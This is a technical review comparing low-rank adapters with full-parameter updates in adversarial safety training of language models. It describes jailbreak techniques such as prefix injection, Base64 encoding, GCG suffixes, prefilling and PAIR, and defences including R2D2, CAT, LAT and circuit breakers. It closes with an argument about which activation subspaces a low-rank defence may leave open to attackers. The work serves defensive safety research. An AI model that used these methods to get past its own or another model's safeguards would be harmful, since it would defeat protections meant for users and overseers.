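# Low-rank adapters versus full-parameter updates in adversarial safety training of language models

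## Jailbreaks, adversarial training and low-rank adapters

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to produce the forbidden content anyway. One defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and change its weights so that it behaves well even under the worst attack they can find. Language models have billions of weights, and changing all of them takes a lot of memory. Most published defences of this kind therefore freeze the original weights and train small add-on matrices called low-rank adapters (LoRA).

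An adapter restricts how training can change a model, and it is unclear whether this restriction matters for safety. Robustness to attacks might require changes that a small adapter cannot represent, or refusing under attack might be a simple enough change that almost any adapter can learn it.

### Why refusal training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified version, P′, of a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse. The attack succeeds if the model's reply is an on-topic answer to P. The attackers considered in the paper can only type into a chat window. It proposes two reasons why such attacks work on models that have had extensive safety training.

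Some jailbreaks work by making a model's training objectives conflict. Developers train the model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe. In a "prefix injection" attack, the user tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely! Here's". Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions like this, and in ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model goes on to give the harmful answer. The attack depends on the exact prefix, and GPT-4 stopped giving harmful answers when Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!".

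The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its refusal training did not cover. GPT-4 could read Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and it answered harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this problem as overfitting, because safety training uses comparatively little data and tends to fit only the patterns in it.

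Attacks that Wei and colleagues built from these two ideas worked against 2023 models on over 96% of the harmful prompts they tried, including every prompt in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. Safeguards have improved since then, but unevenly. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it could find a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack it tried. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but still found vulnerabilities in every system tested. Neither result isolates the effect of training, because commercial safeguards also include filters on inputs and outputs,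 whereas the defences at issue here have to work through the model's weights alone.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

If refusal fails on inputs that training never covered, an obvious remedy is to generate such inputs and train on them. The standard formulation comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

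$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\Big(\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \ell_{\theta}(x+\delta;\; y)\Big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output and $\ell_{\theta}$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The average runs over all the examples in the data. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make to the input. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, a search for weights that keep the average loss low under such changes. A low value of the expression is a guarantee against every attack in $\mathcal{S}$, but not against attacks outside it. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the guarantee depends on how closely the attack used in its place approximates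 it.

For language models, $\mathcal{S}$ is hard to choose because real attackers write text, and searching over text is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2, an earlier defence, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model to produce one adversarial text suffix. The paper's own method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), needs 10 of each. CAT perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that a model first converts each word or word fragment into. The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to real text, but CAT can find small perturbations by following gradients.

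One training step in CAT starts from a harmful request $x$, a safe reply $y$ ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful reply $\hat{y}$.

1. *Inner attack.* The weights stay fixed. The algorithm adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the request's embeddings and adjusts it ten times, each time in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely: $\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + a\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{t}))$, where $a$ is the step size and $f_\theta$ gives the model's probability for a reply. A cap keeps the perturbation of each token small, between 5% and 10% of the typical size of an embedding, depending on the model.
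2. *Outer update.* Now the perturbation stays fixed and the weights move, so that under this attack the safe reply becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
3. *Preserving ordinary behaviour.* The same update includes a third term, computed on ordinary conversations with no attack, which rewards the model for giving its normal answers. Without it, training tends to collapse into a model that refuses everything.

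The attack maximises the probability of one particular harmful reply, while the update minimises a different, combined loss, so strictly speaking this is no longer a min-max problem. Other defences vary the losses and where the attack acts, but still alternate between attacking and updating.

The gain in robustness seems to come from the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small Gemma model with a variant of their method that left out the attack, the model became no more robust. Continuing to attack the model as it changes also helps. *MIXAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with rephrased harmful requests. With this defence, 25% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, still got through under at least one attack, compared with 52.5% when the training attacks all came from the original, undefended model.

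The formula does not restrict which entries of $\theta$ the outer update may change, so a developer can update all of them or freeze nearly all of them.

### The weights that training can change

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token of text as a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Some defences directly attack or train the contents of this stream.

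Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens and has four weight matrices, known as projections. The model compares the outputs of the query and key projections to set how much information one token receives from another. The value projection computes that information, and the output projection writes the result back into the stream. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token separately. Its gate and up projections each expand the token's vector into a wider space. The model passes the gate projection's output through a simple nonlinear function and multiplies it by the up projection's output. The down projection then returns the product to the original width.

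Many of the experiments use Llama 3 8B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an MLP width of 14,336. The query and output projections are 4,096 by 4,096. The key and value projections are a quarter of that size because groups of attention heads share them. In the older Llama 2 7B they were square, as *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) shows. Each layer's seven matrices hold about 218 million weights, 81% of them in the MLP. The 32 layers together hold nearly 7 billion weights, and most of the remaining billion are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

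### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learning a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. $A$ maps an input vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ maps those to an output vector with $d$ entries. The correction therefore depends on at most $r$ independent directions in its input and changes the output along at most $r$ independent directions, while a full-parameter update has no such limit.

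$B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Dividing it by $r$ is meant to keep the correction's strength comparable across ranks, but it does not always do so, which makes ranks harder to compare. After training, the developer can add the scaled product $BA$ to $W$, so the model runs as fast as before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. An adapter on it has $r \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096)$:

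| Update | Trainable numbers, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Share of the matrix | All seven projections, 32 layers of Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | 2.6 million |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% | 42 million |
| Rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 168 million |
| Full | 16,777,216 | 100% | 7.0 billion |

Besides an adapter's rank, the developer chooses its target modules (the kinds of matrix that get an adapter) and its placement (the layers that get one). Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later users copied them. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, rank-256 adapters on attention alone did worse in ordinary fine-tuning than rank-128 adapters on the MLP alone, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Two defences can therefore both use rank 16 and still differ a good deal in what they can change.

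Hu and colleagues pointed out that low-rank adapters can express roughly what full fine-tuning can if they are applied to every weight matrix and their rank $r$ is raised to the full rank of the weights. They hypothesized that a much lower rank is enough, because the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

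### Why adapters became the default

The main reason is memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard accounting for training with Adam, the most common optimiser, when most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers. Each trainable parameter takes 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient. The optimiser also keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, the convention *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB, before counting activations, the intermediate results stored to compute gradients. The A100 graphics processors common in academic clusters have 40 or 80 GB.

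With adapters, the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, or 16 GB in total. The 42 million trainable parameters of a rank-16 adapter add less than 1 GB at 16 bytes each. Activations also take memory, sometimes a lot. *MIXAT* lists 56 GB for its adapter training of Llama 3 8B, which still fits on a single H200 processor.

Full-parameter training of a model this size is feasible but needs more hardware. ZeRO was designed to split those 16 bytes per parameter across many processors, and eight of them would hold 16 GB each. The extra hardware matters to an academic group that wants to compare many training settings. Adapters also do little to reduce the computation for the inner attack, the other large demand of adversarial training, because the attack has to run the whole model forwards and backwards whichever weights the outer update can change.

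Xhonneux and colleagues say they used LoRA on all linear layers, with the frozen weights compressed to 4 bits each, because fine-tuning the full model would have taken too much computing power. That is a good reason for a research group with limited resources, but it isn't evidence that full-parameter training would have given the same robustness.

### Measuring robustness and what it costs

The basic measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Usually another model, trained to recognise harmful text, judges the answers. ASR is measured separately for each attack, and a model can resist one attack but be vulnerable to another. *MIXAT* therefore adds the "at least one" attack success rate (ALO-ASR), which counts a request as broken if any attack in a set succeeds on it. When the MIXAT experiments retrained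 Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, with CAT, the automated attack AutoDAN never succeeded and another, PAIR, succeeded 55% of the time, while the ALO-ASR over the whole set was 67.5%. ALO-ASR is the more relevant measure because an attacker can try many attacks, although it depends on which ones the evaluator included.

Measuring a model's usefulness requires both capability benchmarks and tests of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. Capability benchmarks test what the model knows and can do. MMLU and ARC use multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench scores open-ended answers to instructions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original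 system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

Adversarial training can make a model refuse many harmless requests while barely changing its score on capability benchmarks such as MMLU. In the *MIXAT* results for Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score falls from 60.8 to 59.1 after training, while compliance with XSTest's safe prompts falls from 98% to 40%, so reporting only MMLU would leave out most of the damage. Xhonneux and colleagues noted that this is partly because such benchmarks normally skip the chat format people use, which is where an over-trained model refuses. Their example is a Zephyr model trained with R2D2, which refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to explain bomb-making when asked politely.

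### Two questions about rank

Two arguments suggest that low-rank adapters could make adversarial training less effective. Mądry and colleagues found that image classifiers need much more capacity to withstand attacks than to label ordinary pictures correctly, because the boundary between classes has to be more complicated. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which seems at odds with confining them to under 1% of its weights. Both arguments apply only loosely to adapters, though. Mądry's networks were trained from scratch, while an adapter adjusts a model that already has billions of weights and can already refuse requests. A small correction may be enough to make it use that ability more widely.

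Evidence from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that rank matters little. Thinking Machines found that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that even rank 1 matches it in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. But those experiments measured average performance on ordinary inputs, and two models with the same average can differ on the worst-case inputs an attacker looks for. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two kinds of training produce weight matrices with very different internal structure, which is some reason to test whether their worst-case behaviour differs too.

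Comparing low-rank adapters with full-parameter updates raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether low rank limits robustness, meaning that full-parameter training can reach some attack success rate that a rank-$r$ adapter cannot, however long it trains. This question only makes sense for models that still answer ordinary requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and an adapter may well be able to produce such a model. The second is whether, when both methods reach the same attack success rate, the adapter-trained model refuses more harmless requests or loses more capability.

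Attack success rate alone cannot show whether one training method gives a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness than another. *MIXAT* reports an experiment that multiplies a trained adapter by a constant between 0 and 1.5, with no further training. As the constant rises, attacks succeed less often, but past 1 the model loses much of its usefulness through over-refusal. One adapter can therefore produce models ranging from undefended to over-refusing. If a fully fine-tuned model has a lower attack success rate than an adapted one, it may have a better trade-off, or it may have given up more usefulness for robustness along the same one.

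## Which weights the published defences train

Of four defences published in 2024, CAT and representation rerouting (RR) train adapters, and R2D2 probably changes every weight. The latent adversarial training (LAT) paper does not specify which weights were trained in its jailbreak experiments. R2D2 trains the model against adversarial text, CAT against perturbed embeddings, and LAT against perturbed hidden activations. RR uses no attack during training and changes the hidden activations that harmful text produces.

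### R2D2: attacks made of text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 and a benchmark of harmful requests that most later papers use. R2D2 uses the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack, which adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by gradients, to make a chosen harmful reply more likely. One such attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, which was too slow to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and continues to improve them as the model changes. Each training step draws 8 requests from the pool, runs five GCG steps on them against the current model and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

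Write $x'$ for an attacked request, $\hat{y}$ for the harmful reply and $y$ for a fixed refusal. The update minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R2D2}} = \underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x')\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x')}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and the "toward" term raises the probability of the refusal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a large set of harmless conversations.

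R2D2 probably trains all of the model's parameters, although Mazeika and colleagues do not say so explicitly. Their algorithm updates the parameters $\theta$ and includes no adapter, and training took 16 hours on eight A100s. They also started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained for chat, so R2D2 had to teach chat and refusal together. The Center for AI Safety released the resulting model, *zephyr_7b_r2d2*, as a complete set of 7.24 billion weights. This is consistent with a full update but does not prove one, because merging an adapter into the original weights would produce a file of the same size.

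Other details of the R2D2 recipe are uncertain too. Mazeika and colleagues give 500 training steps, but Xhonneux and colleagues found 2,000 in the code repository, with 32 harmful and 224 harmless examples in each batch. Anyone rerunning R2D2 with adapters would first have to decide which version to copy.

### CAT: attacks on the embeddings

CAT keeps the three-part structure of the R2D2 loss and replaces the text attack with a perturbation $\delta$ of the request's embeddings. With the default weights that Xhonneux and colleagues chose, the update minimises

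$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}} = 0.5\,\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;0.5\,\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

where $x_u$ and $y_u$ are a harmless request and its normal answer. Training uses seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

The away terms of R2D2 and CAT differ in how hard they push once the harmful reply is already unlikely. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful reply. R2D2's term is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ falls. CAT's term is $\log p$, so its slope is constant and training keeps pushing $p$ down however small it already is. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's term in CAT, their own method, and could not find a model that was both robust and useful. CAT's own away term tended to dominate in early runs, and the model stopped answering harmless requests, so they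 added cut-offs that limit how far training pushes the toward and away terms.

The paper's hyperparameter tables list the learning rate, batch size, cut-offs and quantisation, but not the rank of CAT's adapters. The perturbation enters before the first layer, so adapters anywhere in the network can learn to counteract it.

### LAT: attacks on hidden activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attacked the model from inside the network. They perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, only at the positions of the user's request, with a separate size cap for each layer. They chose four evenly spaced layers after finding that attacks on several layers usually worked better than attacks on one.

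The attacker looks for perturbations that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-f_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

and the model then trains on the same expression with $y$ and $\hat{y}$ exchanged, plus a term that protects ordinary behaviour. The away term therefore has R2D2's form. For Llama 2 the protective term is the fine-tuning loss on UltraChat. For Llama 3 it is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and the original model's predictions, which measures how far they have drifted apart, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it generally preserved performance better.

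The full jailbreak defence combines these latent attacks with embedding attacks like CAT's. On Llama 3 8B it cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training without latent or embedding attacks cut the same two rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so the data and the loss account for much of the gain. The MMLU score fell only when training included the attacks, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

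The position of a perturbation determines which weights can counteract it. Weights in the first 29 layers never process a perturbation added at layer 30. They can change the activations to which the attacker adds it, but only the last few layers can correct its effect. Adapters of any rank would therefore do little against LAT's attacks at later layers if they were placed only in the early layers.

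Sheshadri and colleagues do not say whether the jailbreak runs trained adapters or the whole model. They mention rank-64 adapters only for separate unlearning experiments. Every run except R2D2 used a single A100 or H100, and a standard full update of Llama 3 8B would not fit on one with 80 GB. This suggests that the runs trained adapters, but some optimisers need less memory for a full update of this size. LAT's jailbreak scores should not count as evidence about either kind of training until someone establishes which weights the runs trained.

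### RR: rerouting harmful activations

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, removed the attack from training. They argued that a model can be tricked into starting a harmful answer in very many ways, but that the internal states that produce the answer should be much the same each time. Their method, representation rerouting (RR), trains those states to become useless, so that the model stops answering and either refuses or produces nonsense.

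The method compares two models on the same text, the frozen original and a copy with adapters. Let $h(x)$ be the original's hidden activations and $h'(x)$ the adapted copy's. On harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so training stops pushing once the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones. On harmless text $x_r$, a retain loss penalises any change:

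$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The balance between them shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Here $\alpha$ is an overall multiplier, set to 10 for Llama 3 8B and 5 for Mistral 7B, and is unrelated to an adapter's scaling constant. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses.

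Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters on all linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20. Training took 150 steps with batches of 16, or about 20 minutes on one A100. Stopping the adapters at layer 20 does not weaken the rerouting, because later layers cannot affect activations at layer 20 and would get no gradient from the rerouting loss. A full-parameter version of RR could likewise reroute activations only through those 21 layers, which hold about 4.6 billion weights in Llama 3 8B. The paper does not report the adapters' rank, but at rank 16 they would have about 28 million trainable parameters.

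RR depends heavily on its training data. Llama 3 normally refuses harmful requests, and a refusal does not produce the harmful activations that RR needs to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore removed many of the requests from the training text and kept the harmful answers. The harmless set includes UltraChat, extra refusals for Llama 3, and XSTest. Training on XSTest prompts should improve a model's XSTest score, so the benchmark cannot fairly measure over-refusal in these RR models. Zou's group instead measured it on 500 real user requests from WildChat. Refusals rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral, while the R2D2 model refused 10.6%.

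### The argument for adapters in RR

Xhonneux's group used adapters to save computing power. Zou and colleagues said they used them because adapters provided "greater stability and improved retention performance" compared with changing the weights directly. If they are right, low rank helps this kind of defence by reducing the damage to ordinary behaviour for a given gain in robustness.

The idea is plausible because the retain loss constrains the model only on the harmless text in its training set. A full update has many more ways than an adapter to keep that loss low while changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Adapters are also convenient for RR, which needs the original model's activations at every step. Switching the adapter off recovers them without a second copy of the weights.

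But the paper contains no experiment that tests the claim. Its ablations vary the data and the loss but use adapters in every arm. On Llama 3, adding text that gets past the refusal mechanism lowered average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving out the refusal examples lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced capability. Two alternative losses that push activations towards random vectors failed to converge on Llama 3. One of them, taken from the unlearning method RMU, worked on Mistral, where it gave lower attack success than RR (2.8% against 7.0%) and a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). Stability in this family of methods therefore depends on the loss and the model. Zou's group may well have seen in preliminary runs whether it also depends on rank, but they reported no full-parameter arm. RMU itself does not need adapters, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran it by training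 MLP weights directly in a few layers.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a small change could block many attacks. Zou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise harmful answers from the activations of a single layer, without changing any of the model's weights. When the classifier fired, the system stopped generating and returned a refusal. Over five test conditions on Mistral, average attack success fell from 80.6% to 19.0%, compared with 11.2% for RR at about the same refusal rate on ordinary requests. A linear classifier reads only one direction in the activations, so one direction carried most of the information needed to catch these attacks. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier, and one who optimised against it would probably do better.

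RR also worked with adapters in only three layers. For LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts images, Zou and colleagues froze the image encoder, applied the rerouting loss at layer 16 and put adapters only in layers 14 to 16. They then attacked the model with images optimised to make it begin a compliant answer. The model complied with 91.0% of 133 harmful requests before training and 14.3% after, while its scores on two image-understanding benchmarks changed by no more than half a point. Adding an instruction to the prompt to refuse unsafe questions did not help against the same attack (96.2% compliance).

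The attack optimised the opening of the answer, while RR is designed to interrupt a harmful answer after it has begun, so the result does not show that three layers of adapters are enough for worst-case robustness. An attack on the rerouted activations themselves would be a harder test.

### The settings side by side

| Defence | Where the attack or representation loss acts | Weights trained | Rank |
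|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Text added to the request | Probably all | No adapter |
| CAT | Input embeddings | Adapters on all linear layers, 4-bit frozen weights | Not stated |
| LAT, jailbreak runs | Embeddings, and residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | Not stated | Not stated |
| RR, text models | Activations at layers 10 and 20 (rerouting loss) | Adapters on all linear layers, 0 to 20 | Not stated |
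| RR, image model | Activations at layer 16 (rerouting loss) | Adapters in layers 14 to 16 | Not stated |

None of the original papers on CAT, LAT or RR gives a rank for its jailbreak defence, so later users have had to take one from released code or choose their own. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) lists one adapter recipe with a rank of 16, a scaling constant of 16 and target layers 10 and 20. Those are RR's layers, so the recipe is most likely a version of RR. Because the scaling constant equals the rank, the multiplier on the adapter's update is exactly 1. The recipe puts adapters on all layers instead of stopping at layer 20, but if its rerouting loss acts only at layers 10 and 20, the adapters above layer 20 get no gradient from that loss.

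### R2D2 against adapter-trained models

If R2D2 was a full update, its scores allow a rough comparison of full-parameter and adapter training, in which adapters appear to do much better. Zou and colleagues tested models derived from Mistral 7B under ten conditions, from plain harmful requests to direct manipulation of the activations. On average, attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time against the ordinary Mistral chat model, 31.7% against R2D2 and 9.8% against the adapter-trained RR. R2D2 also scored lower than RR on MT-Bench, 6.0 against 7.5.

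R2D2 did better than RR against GCG (7.8% attack success versus 11.2%) and slightly better against requests translated into other languages, but far worse against attacks that look nothing like GCG. Prefilling succeeded 46.9% of the time against R2D2 and 4.9% against RR. For PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the figures were 59.9% and 23.3%. Mazeika and colleagues had already noticed that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one it trained on, and suggested training on a more diverse set of attacks.

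Three other papers compare R2D2 with a different defence. R2D2's figure comes first in each cell below. Lower is better for the two attacks, and higher is better for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10.

| Evaluation | Compared with R2D2 | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | RR on Mistral 7B | 7.8% / 11.2% | 59.9% / 23.3% | 6.0 / 7.5 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Their embedding-attack training on Zephyr 7B | 0% / 5% | 60% / 10% | 5.7 / 5.5 |
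| *MIXAT* | CAT on Zephyr 7B, retrained | 0% / 12.5% | 7.5% / 55% | 5.0 / 5.4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Embedding-attack training on Llama 2 7B | 0.7% / 1.9% | 6.5% / 3.0% | 5.7 / 6.2 |

R2D2 has the lower GCG rate in every row. The PAIR results are inconsistent even for R2D2. PAIR succeeded against the released R2D2 model 60% of the time in Xhonneux's evaluation (the paper's table gives 60%, but its text gives 40%) and 7.5% of the time in *MIXAT*'s. PAIR's success rate against the same defence can vary widely because it depends on which model does the rewriting and how many attempts it gets.

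Measured attack success also depends on the judge. The Llama 2 figures in the last row come from StrongReject, an automated grader designed to avoid counting failed attacks as successes. When Sheshadri and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier instead, PAIR's success rate rose from 6.5% to 18.0% against R2D2 and from 3.0% to 17.7% against embedding-attack training, narrowing the gap between the two defences from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3.

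*MIXAT* also reports how useful the models remained. The R2D2 model complied with 33.6% of XSTest's safe prompts and answered 30% of a set of simple harmless requests, compared with 50% and 95% for the retrained CAT model. Although R2D2 refused more, it was no more robust, since at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests, compared with 67.5% for CAT. The difference in robustness amounts to only four of the 40 requests tested, but the difference in usefulness is too large to be due to chance.

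### Why these scores cannot isolate rank

None of these comparisons changes only the set of trainable weights. RR and R2D2 also differ in nearly everything else. R2D2 started from a base model and RR from a finished chat model, which alone could account for much of the difference in MT-Bench scores. R2D2 trained its model to give a fixed refusal under one kind of text attack, while RR trained its model to disrupt internal activations without using any attacks.

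CAT and R2D2 are more alike. Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAT on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless conversations from UltraChat, as R2D2 did. But they started from a Zephyr model already trained for chat, and their method uses a different attack, a different away term and compressed weights. Because of these differences, comparing the scores can't show whether the adapter helped, hurt or made no difference.

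The Llama 2 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues holds the most factors constant. They started each defence from the same chat model and added each attack to the same form of refusal training. The defences still differ in both attack and computation. R2D2 used about 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, and the embedding attack used 9 times as many. The paper does not specify which weights its jailbreak runs trained, so the comparison may not involve adapters.

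The choice of training attack can matter more than any difference between R2D2 and the adapter-trained models. *MIXAT* reports four variants of its defence on Zephyr 7B, trained with the same loss functions on different mixtures of attacks. Training on rephrased requests alone left 77.5% of harmful requests open to at least one attack, the same as for R2D2. Adding embedding perturbations to the rephrased requests lowered this to 15%, and adding GCG attacks as well lowered it to 7.5%. Comparing R2D2 with only the weakest variant would make full and low-rank training look equally good, while comparing it with only the strongest would make low-rank training look ten times better.

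RR and *MIXAT*, which train adapters, have lower attack success rates than R2D2, which updates all parameters, on most of the attacks tested. This is evidence that low rank doesn't severely limit robustness, since a severe limit should keep the rates of adapter-trained models well above those of a fully updated model. A milder limit remains possible, because none of these papers tests whether RR or *MIXAT* would have even lower rates with full-parameter updates.

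GCG is the only attack on which R2D2 leads consistently, and most of that lead probably comes from training on GCG attacks rather than from updating all the weights. In the *MIXAT* variants, adding GCG attacks to training that already included rephrasings and embedding perturbations reduced GCG's success rate from 12.5% of requests to 2.5%, or one request in 40.

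## Theory: when a rank limit could cap robustness

The published scores do not rule out a mild rank limit, and linear algebra shows how one could arise. An adapter of rank $r$ responds to at most $r$ directions in its input. If a harmful input has no component along those directions, the adapted layer gives the same output as the original. How much this matters depends on how many directions a defence has to cover.

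### One linear layer

The following derivation is an illustration, not a published result. A single linear layer with frozen weights $W$ and an adapter turns an input $h$ into

$$W'h = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAh$$

Suppose that the harmful inputs fill a subspace $S$ with $k$ dimensions, so that it takes $k$ independent directions to describe them all. Setting all $r$ numbers in $Ah$ to zero imposes only $r$ linear conditions on $S$, so

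$$\dim\{h\in S : Ah=0\}\;\geq\;k-r$$

For every input in this set, $W'h = Wh$, so RR's rerouting loss stays at its maximum of 1 (assuming $Wh$ is not zero). Neither longer training nor a larger $\alpha$ changes this while $A$ has only $r$ rows. Bringing the loss to zero on every harmful input therefore requires $r \geq k$. Rank $k$ is also enough, because an update equal to $-2W$ on $S$ and to zero on all perpendicular directions has rank at most $k$ and reverses every harmful output.

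The average loss can be very low even when the rank is far too small. Suppose that $k=64$, $r=16$, $W$ preserves lengths and angles, and harmful inputs point in random directions within $S$. On average, a quarter of an input's squared length lies in the 16 directions that the adapter covers. An adapter that subtracts eight times that part of the input brings the loss to zero whenever the part contains at least one eighth of the squared length, as it does for about 97% of inputs. Yet the loss is still 1 everywhere on a 48-dimensional subspace. Ordinary harmful requests in a test set would almost never fall near that subspace, but an attacker would search for it.

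The same reasoning applies to an attacker who perturbs activations, as in LAT. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the layer's input, the output changes by $W\delta + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\delta$. When $A\delta = 0$, the second term vanishes and the perturbation has the same effect on this layer as it had before training. If the layer's input has 4,096 dimensions, a rank-16 adapter leaves the effect of perturbations unchanged in a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions. Most of those dimensions are probably useless to the attacker, so the important number is again $k$, the number of dimensions along which a perturbation produces harmful answers.

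Some work suggests $k$ could be small. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) gives a proof that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. But $k$ depends on all the perturbations an attacker could use, and many low-rank perturbations can together span a large space if each uses different directions.

### Why the bound is weak in a whole network

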